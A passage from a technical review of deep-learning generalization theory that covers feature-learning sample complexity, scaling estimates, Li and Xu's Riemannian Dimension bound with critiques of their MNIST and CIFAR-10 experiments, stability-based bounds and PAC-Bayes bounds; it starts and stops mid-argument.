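The full theorem requires on the order of $d^2r\kappa^2$ examples and $r^p\kappa^{2p}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly $M$ acts on the relevant directions. For $d=1000$, three relevant directions ($r=3$), degree $p=4$ and $\kappa=1$, this gives three million examples and 81 neurons, while a rotation-invariant kernel needs about $10^{12}$ examples. But the proof raises the logarithms to the fifth power for the examples and the twenty-fifth for the neurons. If the logarithm is 10, the requirements become $3\times10^{11}$ examples and about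 $10^{27}$ neurons. The theorem is good evidence about how the sample count grows with $d$, but its guarantee doesn't cover any network we could build.

It also requires $M$ to detect every relevant direction. For the target $z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the input's component along one unknown direction, $M$ is zero and the first step doesn't find that direction. Many small steps can still find it. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues showed that if the lowest-degree part of such a target has degree $k\ge3$, gradient descent that uses each example once needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples. The starting neuron's overlap with the right direction is only about $1/\sqrt d$, and the signal is proportional to that overlap to the power $k-1$.

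Reusing examples helps more than we might expect. After a step on an example, the neuron's output on that example has shifted in proportion to its label, so a second gradient on it depends on powers of the label such as $y^2$. For $y=z^3-3z$, the label itself has no correlation with $z^2$, but $y^2$ does, since it tends to be large when $z$ is far from zero. Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2024 that a two-layer network trained this way learns any polynomial of a single direction from about $d$ examples, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the degree. For $z^3-3z$ the orders of magnitude are:

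| Method | Examples | With $d=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | $d^3$ | 1 billion |
| Gradient descent, each example used once | $d^2$ | 1 million |
| Gradient descent with reused examples | $d$ | 1,000 |

Gradient descent learns a target that depends on several coordinates more easily when it can pick them up one at a time. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues studied this in the mean-field regime, using inputs with $d$ random ±1 coordinates. The target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ can be learned from about $d$ examples. Its first term gives neurons a signal to put weight on $x_1$. Once they do, $x_1x_2$ gives a signal for $x_2$, and then the last term gives one for $x_3$. When the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the signal for each coordinate depends on already having weight on the other two, so training stalls at this sample size.

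Abbe and colleagues proved that this staircase structure, in which each product adds at most one new coordinate, is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from about $d$ examples. Allen-Zhu and Li's residual-network target also has this structure because of its linear part. *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024) extends the analysis to Gaussian inputs and arbitrary directions.

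These theorems bound the test error of feature-learning networks more sharply than classical theory could. They do this by assuming enough about the inputs and the target to calculate which features training will find, but nobody knows how to write down such an assumption for photographs.

### Scaling arguments for deeper networks

The training dynamics are much harder to solve with a second hidden layer. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) avoid solving them and estimate only how the required number of examples scales. They consider networks trained with noise and weight decay until they reach equilibrium, where the probability of each function depends on its probability in a random network and on how well it fits the data.

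Let $q$ be the probability that a random network already matches the target well. Each example can increase the relative probability of such networks by only a limited factor, so learning the target well requires at least on the order of $\ln(1/q)$ examples, with a factor that depends on the noise. This inequality has a short proof, but $q$ is difficult to compute, so Rubin and colleagues use approximations. They propose several patterns of feature learning, estimate $\ln(1/q)$ for each, and take the smallest estimate.

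The main example is a network with two hidden layers, of widths $W_1$ and $W_2$, that learns the target $z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the component of the $d$-dimensional input along one direction. Without feature learning, the estimated number of training examples needed is $d^3$. If $m$ neurons in the second hidden layer specialise in computing $z$, each adds about $d$ to the estimate, because a random neuron is unlikely to single out one direction among $d$. The output layer adds about $W_2/m$, because it relies on only those $m$ neurons. The total $md+W_2/m$ is smallest at $m=\sqrt{W_2/d}$. With $d=1000$ and $W_2=100{,}000$, ten neurons specialise and the estimate is about 20,000 examples instead of a billion.

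In another pattern, first-layer neurons find $z$ and the second layer computes the cubic, which gives $(W_1W_2d)^{1/3}$. Both patterns give order $d$ when the widths grow in proportion to $d$. In experiments, networks of different sizes began to learn at about the same value of $n/d$. Widening the first layer also moved the specialised neurons to the second layer, as the estimates predict.

The same method applies to an attention layer, the component of language models that combines information from different positions in a text. For a cubic target, a context of $c$ positions and a fixed number of attention heads, feature learning lowers the estimate from $cd^3$ to $\sqrt{cd^3}$. Experimental results also matched this scaling.

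The final estimates are useful because they give testable exponents for architectures nobody can solve exactly. They are not rigorous lower bounds, because the approximation can overstate $\ln(1/q)$. They also do not give an upper bound on test error or show how long training takes to reach equilibrium.

Simon and colleagues describe two infinite-depth limits of residual networks. In the first, each layer's contribution shrinks like $1/L$, and the representation changes smoothly from layer to layer. In the second, the contribution shrinks like $1/\sqrt L$, and the representation follows a random path. The two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic language-model architectures, and it is not yet clear which is the better guide to practice.

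### Predicting training instead of bounding error

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the start of a science they call learning mechanics. They want theorists to calculate the typical behaviour of training from first principles and check the numbers against experiments, as physicists do. They describe the emerging theory as favouring "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds".

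Sharpness here means the largest curvature of the training loss. When gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step with learning rate $\eta$, sharpness tends to rise until it is close to $2/\eta$ and then stay there. On a quadratic loss with curvature $c$, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta c$, so the steps diverge once $c$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Later work explains how the resulting oscillations push the network back towards flatter regions, and predicts its path closely. It is still unclear why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

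Predictions of test error are less advanced, and the most precise ones still come from models with fixed features. For kernels, theorists can calculate the expected error on a given target from the eigenvalues. For large networks, test loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents in advance. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable nonlinear model is only a partial account.

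One objection is that this programme lowers the ambition of learning theory. A classical bound holds for every data distribution, and we can compute it without knowing which one produced the data. An average-case prediction depends on a model of the data and guarantees nothing about a particular network. A fitted power law can forecast the loss of a larger model without explaining why the loss is low. But a vacuous bound guarantees nothing either, and known lower bounds show that some worst cases really are bad, so any useful theory has to assume more about the data. The objection is strongest against the programme's practical successes, which mainly concern how to train networks, not why they predict well.

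*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, by the same author as *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, partly revises his earlier sceptical review of the manifesto. He had associated infinite-width theory mainly with the tangent kernel and had credited μP to one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang. On rereading the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier mean-field studies of how signals pass through random networks. He concluded that this tradition had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice, and he now recommends it to mathematically minded newcomers.

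He still thinks the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter are damning for classical bounds, and that mean-field theory and Tensor Programs do not address the puzzles those papers raised. He is right about the general theory of wide networks. Yang and Hu's limit exists for random labels as well as true ones, so a network that learns features in this sense may still have learned nothing that helps it predict.

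## A covering argument evaluated at the trained network

In May 2026, Li and Xu proposed hierarchical covering as a way to avoid the linear and kernel bottleneck while keeping the trained network and its learned features. The method covers the weights separately for each possible set of active feature directions, then covers the collection of all those sets. The bound holds for fully connected networks of any finite width and depth, whatever weights training produces. This is an advance in proof technique, but the bound is far above 1 for every network they trained.

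### Pointwise dimension

In an ordinary covering bound, the entropy term is the same for every function in the class. Li and Xu let it differ from one function to another. Choose a probability distribution π over the class before seeing the data, called a prior. The pointwise dimension of a function $f$ at radius ε is

$$\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))},$$

where $B(f,\varepsilon)$ is the ball of radius ε around $f$. It is small if the prior puts a lot of probability near $f$.

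Suppose a cover has a million balls, so the entropy is 13.8. A uniform prior over the centres gives a pointwise dimension of at most 13.8 everywhere. If we put half the probability on ten favoured centres and spread the rest over the others, functions near the ten have a pointwise dimension of at most 3.0, and the others at most 14.5. A good guess about where training will end up therefore lowers this bound by 10.8, while a bad guess raises it by only 0.7. For the worst function in the class, no prior can improve on the covering number by more than a constant change of radius.

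With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ and every ε satisfy

$$\text{gap}\le\frac54\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}+\ln\frac{m}{\delta}}{2n}}\right)$$

for losses between 0 and 1, where $m$ is 11 for 60,000 examples. The distance that defines the ball can be any that limits how much the gaps of two functions differ. The proof replaces $f$ by a random function drawn from the part of the prior inside the ball. A PAC-Bayes bound controls the gap of the random function at a cost of exactly the pointwise dimension, and the gap of $f$ differs from it by at most ε. Li and Xu also prove a version that combines many radii, as Dudley's integral does.

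They show that the complexity term is optimal in the worst case, in the sense that its largest value in the class is at most twice the largest gap. This result is weaker than it sounds because the theorem measures distance by the difference between two functions' gaps. A ball whose radius is twice the largest gap therefore contains the whole class, and the pointwise dimension at that radius is zero. The analysis of networks instead uses a root-mean-square distance, for which they give one family of problems where the multi-radius bound is tight and another where it is not.

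We cannot estimate a pointwise dimension by sampling from the prior. If the dimension is 1,000, we would need about $e^{1000}$ draws to land in the ball once. The rest of the argument uses the network's layered structure to bound the dimension by a formula.

### Splitting a change exactly, layer by layer

To find out which networks lie in the ball, we need to know how far the outputs move when the weights change. Li and Xu use an exact identity for this instead of the tangent kernel's Taylor expansion.

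If the factors in $3\times2=6$ change to $4$ and $2.5$, the product becomes $10$, an increase of $4$. A first-order expansion gives an increase of $3\times0.5+1\times2=3.5$ because it omits the product of the two changes, $1\times0.5$. Using the new value of the first factor in the first term gives the exact increase, $4\times0.5+1\times2=4$.

The same works for a network with weights $A_1,\dots,A_L$ and a second network with weights $A'_1,\dots,A'_L$. Replace the matrices one at a time, starting from the top. When we replace $A_l$, the layers below still have their trained weights, so the input to layer $l$ is still the trained feature vector $h_{l-1}(x_j)$. The layers above already have their new weights. Let $M_l$ be the most that they can magnify a change, for any network near the trained one. Adding up the $L$ replacements gives

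$$\sum_{j=1}^n\|f'(x_j)-f(x_j)\|^2\le\sum_{l=1}^{L}L\,M_l^2\sum_{j=1}^n\|(A'_l-A_l)\,h_{l-1}(x_j)\|^2.$$

The only inequalities used here are the limit $M_l$, the fact that activations such as the ReLU never increase the distance between two inputs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which produces the factor $L$.

On the right-hand side, each neuron of layer $l$ contributes separately. If its incoming weights change by a vector $v$, it contributes $v^\top G_l v$, where

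$$G_l=\sum_{j=1}^n h_{l-1}(x_j)\,h_{l-1}(x_j)^\top.$$

As in a linear model, even large changes along directions in which the inputs barely vary have almost no effect on the outputs.

### Covering the weights within one subspace

If we knew the active directions of layer $l$ in advance, we would need to cover each neuron's incoming weights only along those directions. Each neuron would then add the layer's effective dimension $D_l$ to the bound, so the layer's $d_l$ neurons would add $d_lD_l$ in total. We get $D_l$ by putting the eigenvalues of $L M_l^2G_l$ into the formula for linear models, with the norm limit set to a constant times the Frobenius norm of all the network's weights together.

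The directions only have to be approximately right. Li and Xu show that a prior spread evenly over the weights in a reference subspace works for every network whose active subspace is close to the reference subspace. Their measure of closeness accounts for the eigenvalues, so an error in a direction matters only as much as the features vary along it.

### Covering the subspaces

We do not know the active directions before training, so the prior also has to cover the possible subspaces. Near the horizontal axis, a line through the origin of the plane is determined by one number, its slope. In general, each of $r$ reference directions can tilt towards each of the other $d_{l-1}-r$ directions, so we need $r(d_{l-1}-r)$ numbers to describe a nearby subspace, or 7,936 numbers for 8 directions among 1,000.

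The Grassmannian is the set of all $r$-dimensional subspaces, and its covering numbers were already known for the case where all directions matter equally. Using that result here would count every active direction as much as the strongest one. Li and Xu prove a version that weights each direction by its own eigenvalue, even though the prior is uniform over subspaces and does not depend on the eigenvalues. The subspace's contribution to the bound for layer $l$ is then at most about $d_{l-1}D_l$. This contribution appears only once per layer because all the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs and therefore share one subspace.

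The complete prior draws a number of directions $r$ for each layer, then a subspace with that many dimensions, then weights inside it. It never uses the learned weights. Adding up the costs gives what they call the Riemannian Dimension:

$$D_{\mathrm R}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((d_l+d_{l-1})\,D_l+\ln(d_{l-1}n)\Big).$$

Up to constants and the choice of ε, the limit on the generalization gap is $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm R}/n}$.

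The factor $d_l+d_{l-1}$ comes from counting parameters. Choosing the weights inside an $r$-dimensional subspace takes $rd_l$ numbers, and choosing the subspace takes $r(d_{l-1}-r)$. Their sum, $r(d_l+d_{l-1}-r)$, is the number of free parameters in a $d_l\times d_{l-1}$ matrix of rank $r$. Ledent and colleagues obtained a similar count by assuming that the weight matrices have low rank. Here the weight matrices can have full rank, because if the inputs to a layer occupy only a few directions, the matrix's effect on other directions hardly changes the outputs.

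### What the formula gives

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and its eigenvalues, including the factor $LM_l^2$, are the same halving sequence as in the linear example. The effective dimension at ε = 0.1 is again about 17, so the layer contributes about 34,000, although it has a million weights.

Large norms loosen this bound much less than they loosen the spectral bounds. If the magnification and the norms together multiplied every eigenvalue by $10^{12}$, the effective dimension would rise from 17 to about 430, and the square root in the bound would grow about fivefold. A bound proportional to the norms would grow by a factor of a million. The increase is this small only if the eigenvalues fall quickly. If they fell slowly, many more directions would count toward the effective dimension.

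Li and Xu describe their improvement over spectral bounds as exponential, but their worked example is a network with a single weight, an input of size $e^t$ and $e^{4t}$ training examples. Their bound shrinks like $\sqrt t\,e^{-2t}$ and the spectral bound like $e^{-t}$. For $t=5$, there are 485 million training examples, and the two expressions are about 0.0001 and 0.007. In terms of the number of training examples $n$, the rate improves from $n^{-1/4}$ to $n^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This improvement is worthwhile, but the example provides little evidence about deep networks.

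Even strong compression does not make the bound small. Ten layers like the one above have a total of 340,000, which gives a bound of 2.4 with 60,000 examples. Every active direction, however weak, adds at least $0.69(d_l+d_{l-1})$ to the total.

The earlier bottleneck example, $f(x)=v\langle u,x\rangle$ with inputs that vary equally in 1,000 directions, is a harder test. Covering all linear functions directly gives an entropy of about 3,300, but for $v=1$ the Riemannian Dimension is about four million if we ignore the unstated constant in the norm limit.

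It is so large because the method counts the directions in which a layer's inputs vary, not the directions its weights use. All 1,000 input directions are active in the first layer, and the formula multiplies their effective dimension by 1,001. Part of this is avoidable. When every direction is active, there is only one possible subspace, so covering the subspaces should add nothing, but the simplified formula still adds $d_{l-1}D_l$. Hierarchical covering therefore solves the problem of not knowing the active subspace, but it helps only in layers whose inputs are already compressed.

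### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Li and Xu trained fully connected ReLU networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers had 2,048 neurons each, and the other seven all had the same width, between 64 and 4,096. The table gives the results at the end of training. The spectral column is the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, divided by the margin. The VC figure is the number of weights $P$ in the formula $PL\log P$. The limit on the gap is $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm R}/n}$, without constants or the added ε.

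| Shared width | Weights | Spectral bound | VC figure | Riemannian Dimension | Limit on the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | $3.1\times10^{15}$ | $9.3\times10^{8}$ | $6.4\times10^{7}$ | 33 | 0.0205 |
| 128 | 6.2 million | $2.7\times10^{15}$ | $9.6\times10^{8}$ | $6.1\times10^{7}$ | 32 | 0.0187 |
| 256 | 6.7 million | $2.1\times10^{15}$ | $1.1\times10^{9}$ | $5.6\times10^{7}$ | 31 | 0.0191 |
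| 512 | 8.4 million | $2.4\times10^{15}$ | $1.3\times10^{9}$ | $5.3\times10^{7}$ | 30 | 0.0186 |
| 1,024 | 14 million | $4.8\times10^{15}$ | $2.3\times10^{9}$ | $5.3\times10^{7}$ | 30 | 0.0215 |
| 2,048 | 35 million | $1.0\times10^{16}$ | $6.1\times10^{9}$ | $5.0\times10^{7}$ | 29 | 0.0160 |
| 4,096 | 115 million | $1.5\times10^{16}$ | $2.1\times10^{10}$ | $4.8\times10^{7}$ | 28 | 0.0210 |

They also trained convolutional residual networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-10. They did not report the spectral bound for these.

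| Layers | Weights | VC figure | Riemannian Dimension | Limit on the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | $6.7\times10^{7}$ | $8.8\times10^{6}$ | 13 | 0.0752 |
| 32 | 0.46 million | $1.9\times10^{8}$ | $1.0\times10^{7}$ | 14 | 0.0695 |
| 44 | 0.66 million | $3.9\times10^{8}$ | $6.3\times10^{6}$ | 11 | 0.0627 |
| 56 | 0.85 million | $6.5\times10^{8}$ | $5.2\times10^{6}$ | 10 | 0.0637 |
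| 74 | 1.14 million | $1.2\times10^{9}$ | $3.2\times10^{6}$ | 8 | 0.0615 |
| 110 | 1.72 million | $2.7\times10^{9}$ | $2.6\times10^{6}$ | 7 | 0.0576 |

The most encouraging result is that the Riemannian Dimension falls by a quarter from the narrowest MNIST network to the widest, while the number of weights grows nineteenfold and the VC figure more than twentyfold. The later layers account for this. In the widest network, the inputs to the last few layers have 4,096 coordinates but only 12 to 15 active directions, about as many as in the narrowest network. Each extra neuron in these layers therefore adds little to the Riemannian Dimension.

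Every limit in the two tables is vacuous. With the trained network held fixed, it would take about 48 million examples to bring the limit for the widest MNIST network down to 1. One of that network's most compressed layers is enough to make its limit vacuous, because 12 active directions in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons add at least 68,000 to the total, which is more than the 60,000 training images.

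### Whether the measure follows the gap

Riemannian Dimension does not order the networks correctly on MNIST, which even a vacuous measure could do. In 11 of the 21 pairs of networks, the network with the smaller Riemannian Dimension also has the smaller gap, which is about what guessing would give. But the gaps differ by only half a percentage point, and the table has a single value for each network, so much of the variation may be noise. The results therefore don't support the measure as a predictor on MNIST, though they aren't strong evidence against it.

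On CIFAR-10, the measure orders 13 of 15 pairs correctly, but predicting that the deeper network has the smaller gap orders 14 correctly. As with the imaginary measure of Jiang and colleagues, six networks that differ only in depth cannot show whether a measure captures anything more than depth.

*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* examined earlier measures based on the fractal dimension of the path that the weights follow during training. It found confounding effects in their correlation with the generalization gap, which is a reason for caution here. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) analysed 52 pretrained ImageNet models from 13 architecture families and found that the effective dimension of their features predicts accuracy. This suggests that feature geometry is worth measuring,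 although the result concerns accuracy rather than the generalization gap.

Li and Xu also tracked the measure during training. After a short initial phase, it fell by orders of magnitude while the VC figure stayed the same, and they conclude that stochastic gradient descent favours networks with a low Riemannian Dimension. Some of this fall could simply come from the weight decay they used in training. Their calculation multiplies the eigenvalues by the squared norms of the weights, so shrinking weights would lower the measure even if the features did not change.

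The experiments do not include random labels, which would be an informative test. A valid bound must be at least about 0.9 for a network that has memorised random labels. Bounds between 7 and 33 meet this requirement, but they do not distinguish memorisation from learning.

### What the reported numbers measure

The Riemannian Dimension is larger than the number of weights in 12 of the 13 networks. This comparison is slightly unfair, because an entropy also accounts for the precision of each weight. Storing every weight in 32 bits gives a finite class whose log-size is 22 times the number of weights. The Riemannian Dimension is half of this log-size for the narrowest MNIST network and about one fiftieth of it for the widest. For ResNet-20, it is almost 50% larger than the log-size, so counting the possible networks gives a better bound.

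On MNIST, most of the total comes from the first three weight matrices. In the narrowest network, 713 of the 763 input directions are active for the first matrix, and all 2,048 are active for the second and third. These layers have essentially no compression, which is when the simplified formula overestimates the contribution from subspaces.

The choice of ε also affects how to read the tables. Li and Xu search for the ε that minimises each network's bound, but the tables do not list these values. The images have 384 active directions for ResNet-20 and none for ResNet-110. Every ResNet receives the same images, so the difference must come from a change in the threshold for counting a direction, not from greater compression of the images. A count of zero means that even the strongest direction falls below the threshold.

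We can estimate the chosen ε from the reported ranks. If the search minimised $\varepsilon+\sqrt{D_{\mathrm R}/n}$, raising ε slightly above the chosen value cannot have lowered the sum. For the widest MNIST network, ε must then be about 5 or more, in units of the loss. But the loss lies between 0 and 1, so a ball of radius $\sqrt2$ contains every network, and the true pointwise dimension at the chosen radius is zero. At the more useful precision of 0.1, the formula would give more than twice the reported $4.8\times10^7$.

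Li and Xu treat the ResNets as fully connected networks, which ignores the shared filters and skip connections. They also randomly compress each layer's features to one eighth of their original dimension to save memory before counting active directions. This count, the rank, can't exceed the compressed dimension. Every rank listed for ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 equals that maximum, so the true ranks could be much higher.

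The widths are also inconsistent. ResNet-20 has an early layer with 16,384 inputs and 2,048 reported active directions. Treated as a fully connected layer of constant width, it would add at least 46 million to the Riemannian Dimension, but the reported total for the whole network is 8.8 million. It would also have 268 million weights, while the table lists 0.27 million for the whole network. The calculation must have used different widths, so the ResNet numbers are not a direct evaluation of the theorem.

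The magnification factors $M_l$ are a smaller concern. Li and Xu replace them with the product of the spectral norms of the layers above, measured at the trained weights. They acknowledge that this gives a certified bound only if the product is also large enough for all nearby networks. Network verification software could calculate sharper values, which would probably lower the measure, but the factors enter it only through a logarithm.

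### Features on new inputs

So far we have measured the distance between networks on the training inputs, but the generalization gap also depends on new inputs. A direction in which the features barely vary on the training set may vary strongly elsewhere. Two networks that differ along it would then nearly agree on the training set but disagree on new inputs.

Li and Xu therefore prove two theorems. The first needs no special condition on the features beyond finite average squares, but it replaces $G_l$ by

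$$G_l+n\,\mathbb E\big[h_{l-1}(x)\,h_{l-1}(x)^\top\big],$$

where the average is over the whole data distribution. We cannot calculate this average from the training set.

The second theorem uses only $G_l$, which we can calculate, but assumes the training set shows which directions matter. Along the active directions, the features' variation on new inputs must be at most a constant times their variation on the training set. Along all other directions, their variation on new inputs must stay below a constant times the threshold for counting a direction as active. Both constants affect the bound only mildly when the eigenvalues fall quickly.

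The difficulty is that this condition must hold at every layer and every precision for every network within the norm limit, not just for the trained one. It is therefore itself a uniform convergence statement, about features instead of errors. Li and Xu leave open whether the condition follows from milder assumptions, such as features that rarely take extreme values, and they suggest starting with two-layer networks. In their experiments, they use the second theorem's formula without checking its condition.

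The paper also mentions splitting the sample as a possible solution. Held-out examples would let us estimate how the trained features vary on new inputs, but they would also let us measure the test error directly, and 10,000 of them would be enough to estimate it to within 0.015. So a bound that needs held-out data isn't useful as a guarantee, though it can still help explain why a network predicts well.

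Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows a deeper limitation of both theorems. Reversing the noise in every training input is a reflection, which changes neither the eigenvalues of the inputs nor the length of the weight vector. For a one-layer network, the Riemannian Dimension depends on the data and the weights only through these. The trained classifier therefore has the same bound on the original sample and on the reversed one, where it gets every example wrong. Both theorems also apply to one minus the loss, which makes them two-sided. By the earlier argument, the bound must then be at least about 1 for nearly every training set.

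## Stability, PAC-Bayes and Bayesian measures of a trained network's complexity

Li and Xu's bound fails on Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. One way to avoid this failure is to look at how the learner responds to changes in its training data. If changing a label barely changes the predictions, the learner cannot have memorised that label. Another way is to bound the error of a simpler substitute for the trained network, such as a compressed copy. Both approaches can give values much closer to real test errors than covering bounds do. However, the first needs strong assumptions about training, and the second gives a bound that applies to the substitute, not the trained network.

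### Replacing one noisy label

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, study regression with fixed inputs, where each label is a target value plus independent noise of variance $s^2$. Training finds a local minimum of

$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2+\frac{\tau}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where θ lists all the weights. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $f(x_i;\theta)$ with respect to the weights, taken at the trained weights, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective there. The effective dimension is

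$$d_{\text{stab}}=\mathrm{tr}\Big(\big(H^{-1}\bar G\big)^2\Big),\qquad \bar G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_ig_i^\top.$$

The $g_i$ are tangent-kernel features computed after training instead of at initialisation. For a linear model, $d_{\text{stab}}$ is the ridge regression effective dimension with each factor squared. For a nonlinear model, $H$ has an extra term that depends on the training errors and the curvature of $f$.

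Let $S_{jk}$ be the rate at which the prediction at $x_j$ changes when the label $y_k$ changes. The trace $d_{\text{stab}}$ is the sum of the squares of all $n^2$ rates. It is 0 if the predictions don't depend on the labels and $n$ if each prediction always equals its own label.

If we replace one label $y_i$ with a fresh noisy draw and retrain, the prediction at $x_i$ may change. For Gaussian noise, Kharel and colleagues prove that the square of this change, averaged over the examples and the noise, is at most $4s^2\,\mathbb E[d_{\text{stab}}]/n$.

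In the proof, the old and new predictions have the same distribution, so their mean squared difference is at most four times the variance of one prediction. Differentiating the condition that the gradient of the objective is zero shows that a small change in $y_k$ moves the weights by $H^{-1}g_k/n$ times the change. The Brascamp–Lieb inequality, which for Gaussian noise is the Poincaré inequality, then bounds the variance of a prediction by $s^2$ times the expected sum of its squared derivatives with respect to the $y_k$. Averaging over the inputs gives $d_{\text{stab}}$.

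A standard argument turns stability into a bound on the generalization gap. With half the squared error as the loss and $\hat L$ as the training loss,

$$\mathbb E[\text{gap}]\le\sqrt{\frac{8s^2\,\mathbb E[\hat L]\,\mathbb E[d_{\text{stab}}]}{n}}+\frac{2s^2\,\mathbb E[d_{\text{stab}}]}{n}.$$

We can test this on ridge regression, where the exact gap is $s^2\sum_iS_{ii}/n$. For the halving eigenvalues of the earlier example, with $\tau=0.01$, $s=1$ and 10,000 examples, $d_{\text{stab}}$ is 5.7 and the training loss is about 0.5. The bound is 0.049, and the exact gap is 0.0007. Most of the looseness comes from the first step of the proof, where the inequality would still hold if we replaced all the labels instead of only one.

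### Covering the gradients of one network

Kharel and colleagues also connect $d_{\text{stab}}$ to covering numbers, but they cover the $n$ gradient vectors of a single trained network instead of a class of networks. Let $C(\varepsilon)$ be the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover those vectors, and let ρ be the size of the curvature term in $H$. If $\rho<\tau$, then

$$d_{\text{stab}}\le C(\varepsilon)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau-\rho}.$$

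The ball centres span a space of at most $C(\varepsilon)$ dimensions, and each dimension adds at most 1 to the effective dimension. The part of each gradient outside that space is shorter than $\varepsilon$, so together these parts add at most the second term. If the gradients form 20 clusters of radius 0.1 and $\tau-\rho=0.01$, the effective dimension is at most 21, however many weights the network has.

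Clusters like these can come from the data. If the inputs lie on an $m$-dimensional surface and the gradients change gradually along it, a cover of the surface gives a cover of the gradients, and the bound depends on $m$ instead of the number of input coordinates. In a ReLU network the gradients can jump when a neuron switches on or off, so the bound also depends on how many regions with a fixed set of active neurons contain data. In a network with 51,712 weights, Kharel and colleagues found orders of magnitude fewer occupied regions than weights. Comparing the number of occupied regions with $n$ would be more informative, because $d_{\text{stab}}$ cannot exceed $n$.

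On synthetic data with up to 100 clusters, training reduced the effective dimension below its value at initialisation. On synthetic and benchmark regression data, the bound stayed above the measured gap but close to it in every configuration. No covering bound in the previous sections came nearly as close, although this problem is easier.

Holding the inputs fixed makes the problem easier, but it also means that the model is tested at its training inputs. If the model fits every noisy label exactly, then $d_{\text{stab}}=n$ and the bound is $2s^2$, only twice the true gap of $s^2$. This gap arises because the model has fit the noise at the inputs where it is tested. The theory therefore cannot describe benign overfitting, which depends on new inputs. Kharel and colleagues say that their argument does not carry over directly to random inputs.

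The theorem also assumes that the trained weights follow one smooth path of well-behaved local minima as the labels vary. Following a single solution removes the need for Li and Xu's cover of possible subspaces, which allows for every set of features. The assumption can fail, because gradient descent may jump between minima or stop before reaching one. For one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with inputs of length at most 1, ρ is guaranteed to be at most $\sqrt{2\hat L}$, so the guarantee requires a penalty above 1 when the training loss is 0.5, but only above 0.1 when the loss is 0.005.

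### The Rademacher complexity of an optimizer's updates

Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, introduce an "algorithmically adjusted" Rademacher complexity, which sounds like a direct repair of the classical one. It measures something else. Fix the network partway through training, and let $\xi_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ minus the expected gradient. Let $U$ be the set of updates that an optimizer could make from its current state. For a batch of $B$ examples and random signs $\sigma_i$, the complexity is

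$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{u\in U}\left|\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\sigma_i\langle\xi_i,u\rangle\right|.$$

The adjustment is the choice of $U$. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps along the batch gradient, while Adam rescales each coordinate using earlier gradients, so their sets $U$ differ even at the same weights. The supremum is over directions in which to move one network, not over the networks that training might return.

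Rana and colleagues prove that, on average, the batch gradient's estimate of progress along any available update is off by at most twice this complexity. If the loss is smooth, they also get a lower bound on how much one update reduces the expected loss. When training reuses a fixed dataset, the "expected loss" in the theorem is the average loss on that dataset, so the result does not bound the generalization gap.

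They computed the complexity exactly for a network with three weights and four possible data points. In six settings, the optimizer with the lower complexity also had the lower mean loss at 86.5% to 98.4% of steps. But they had chosen those settings because the rankings by complexity and by mean loss agreed late in preliminary runs. The 1,024 new runs per setting therefore show that the agreement is repeatable in these settings, but they do not show that it is common.

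A larger experiment trained 16 million weights added to the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Every ten updates, a heuristic based on the theory chose between SGD and Adam. After 100 updates, the loss was 1.087 with the heuristic, 1.167 with Adam and 1.294 with SGD. The heuristic evaluated at least 256 sequences for each choice and trained on ten between choices, so the three methods did not use equal computation. Rana and colleagues say that the experiment measures loss on the sequences and does not establish a guarantee.

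### PAC-Bayes bounds and short files

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network that draws its weights from a distribution $Q$ before each prediction. For a prior $P$ chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where KL is a measure of how far $Q$ diverges from $P$. A weight that works equally well anywhere in the prior's range adds nothing. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same centre, a weight that needs a spread 100 times narrower than the prior's adds about 4.1. With 60,000 examples, a gap of 0.2 allows a total divergence of about 4,800, which is enough for roughly 1,200 such weights. All the others must tolerate a great deal of noise.

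John Langford and Rich Caruana used this idea in 2001 for networks with two hidden neurons. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied it to networks with millions of weights, trained on only tens of thousands of examples. They trained the distribution $Q$ to minimise the bound itself and obtained bounds below 1. These bounds apply to the randomised networks, not to the ordinary networks that SGD returns.

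A compression bound covers an ordinary network with fixed weights. Suppose we can store the network in a file of $C$ bits. Give each possible file a prior probability that halves with every extra bit, apart from a small correction. The union bound from the first section, weighted by these probabilities, gives

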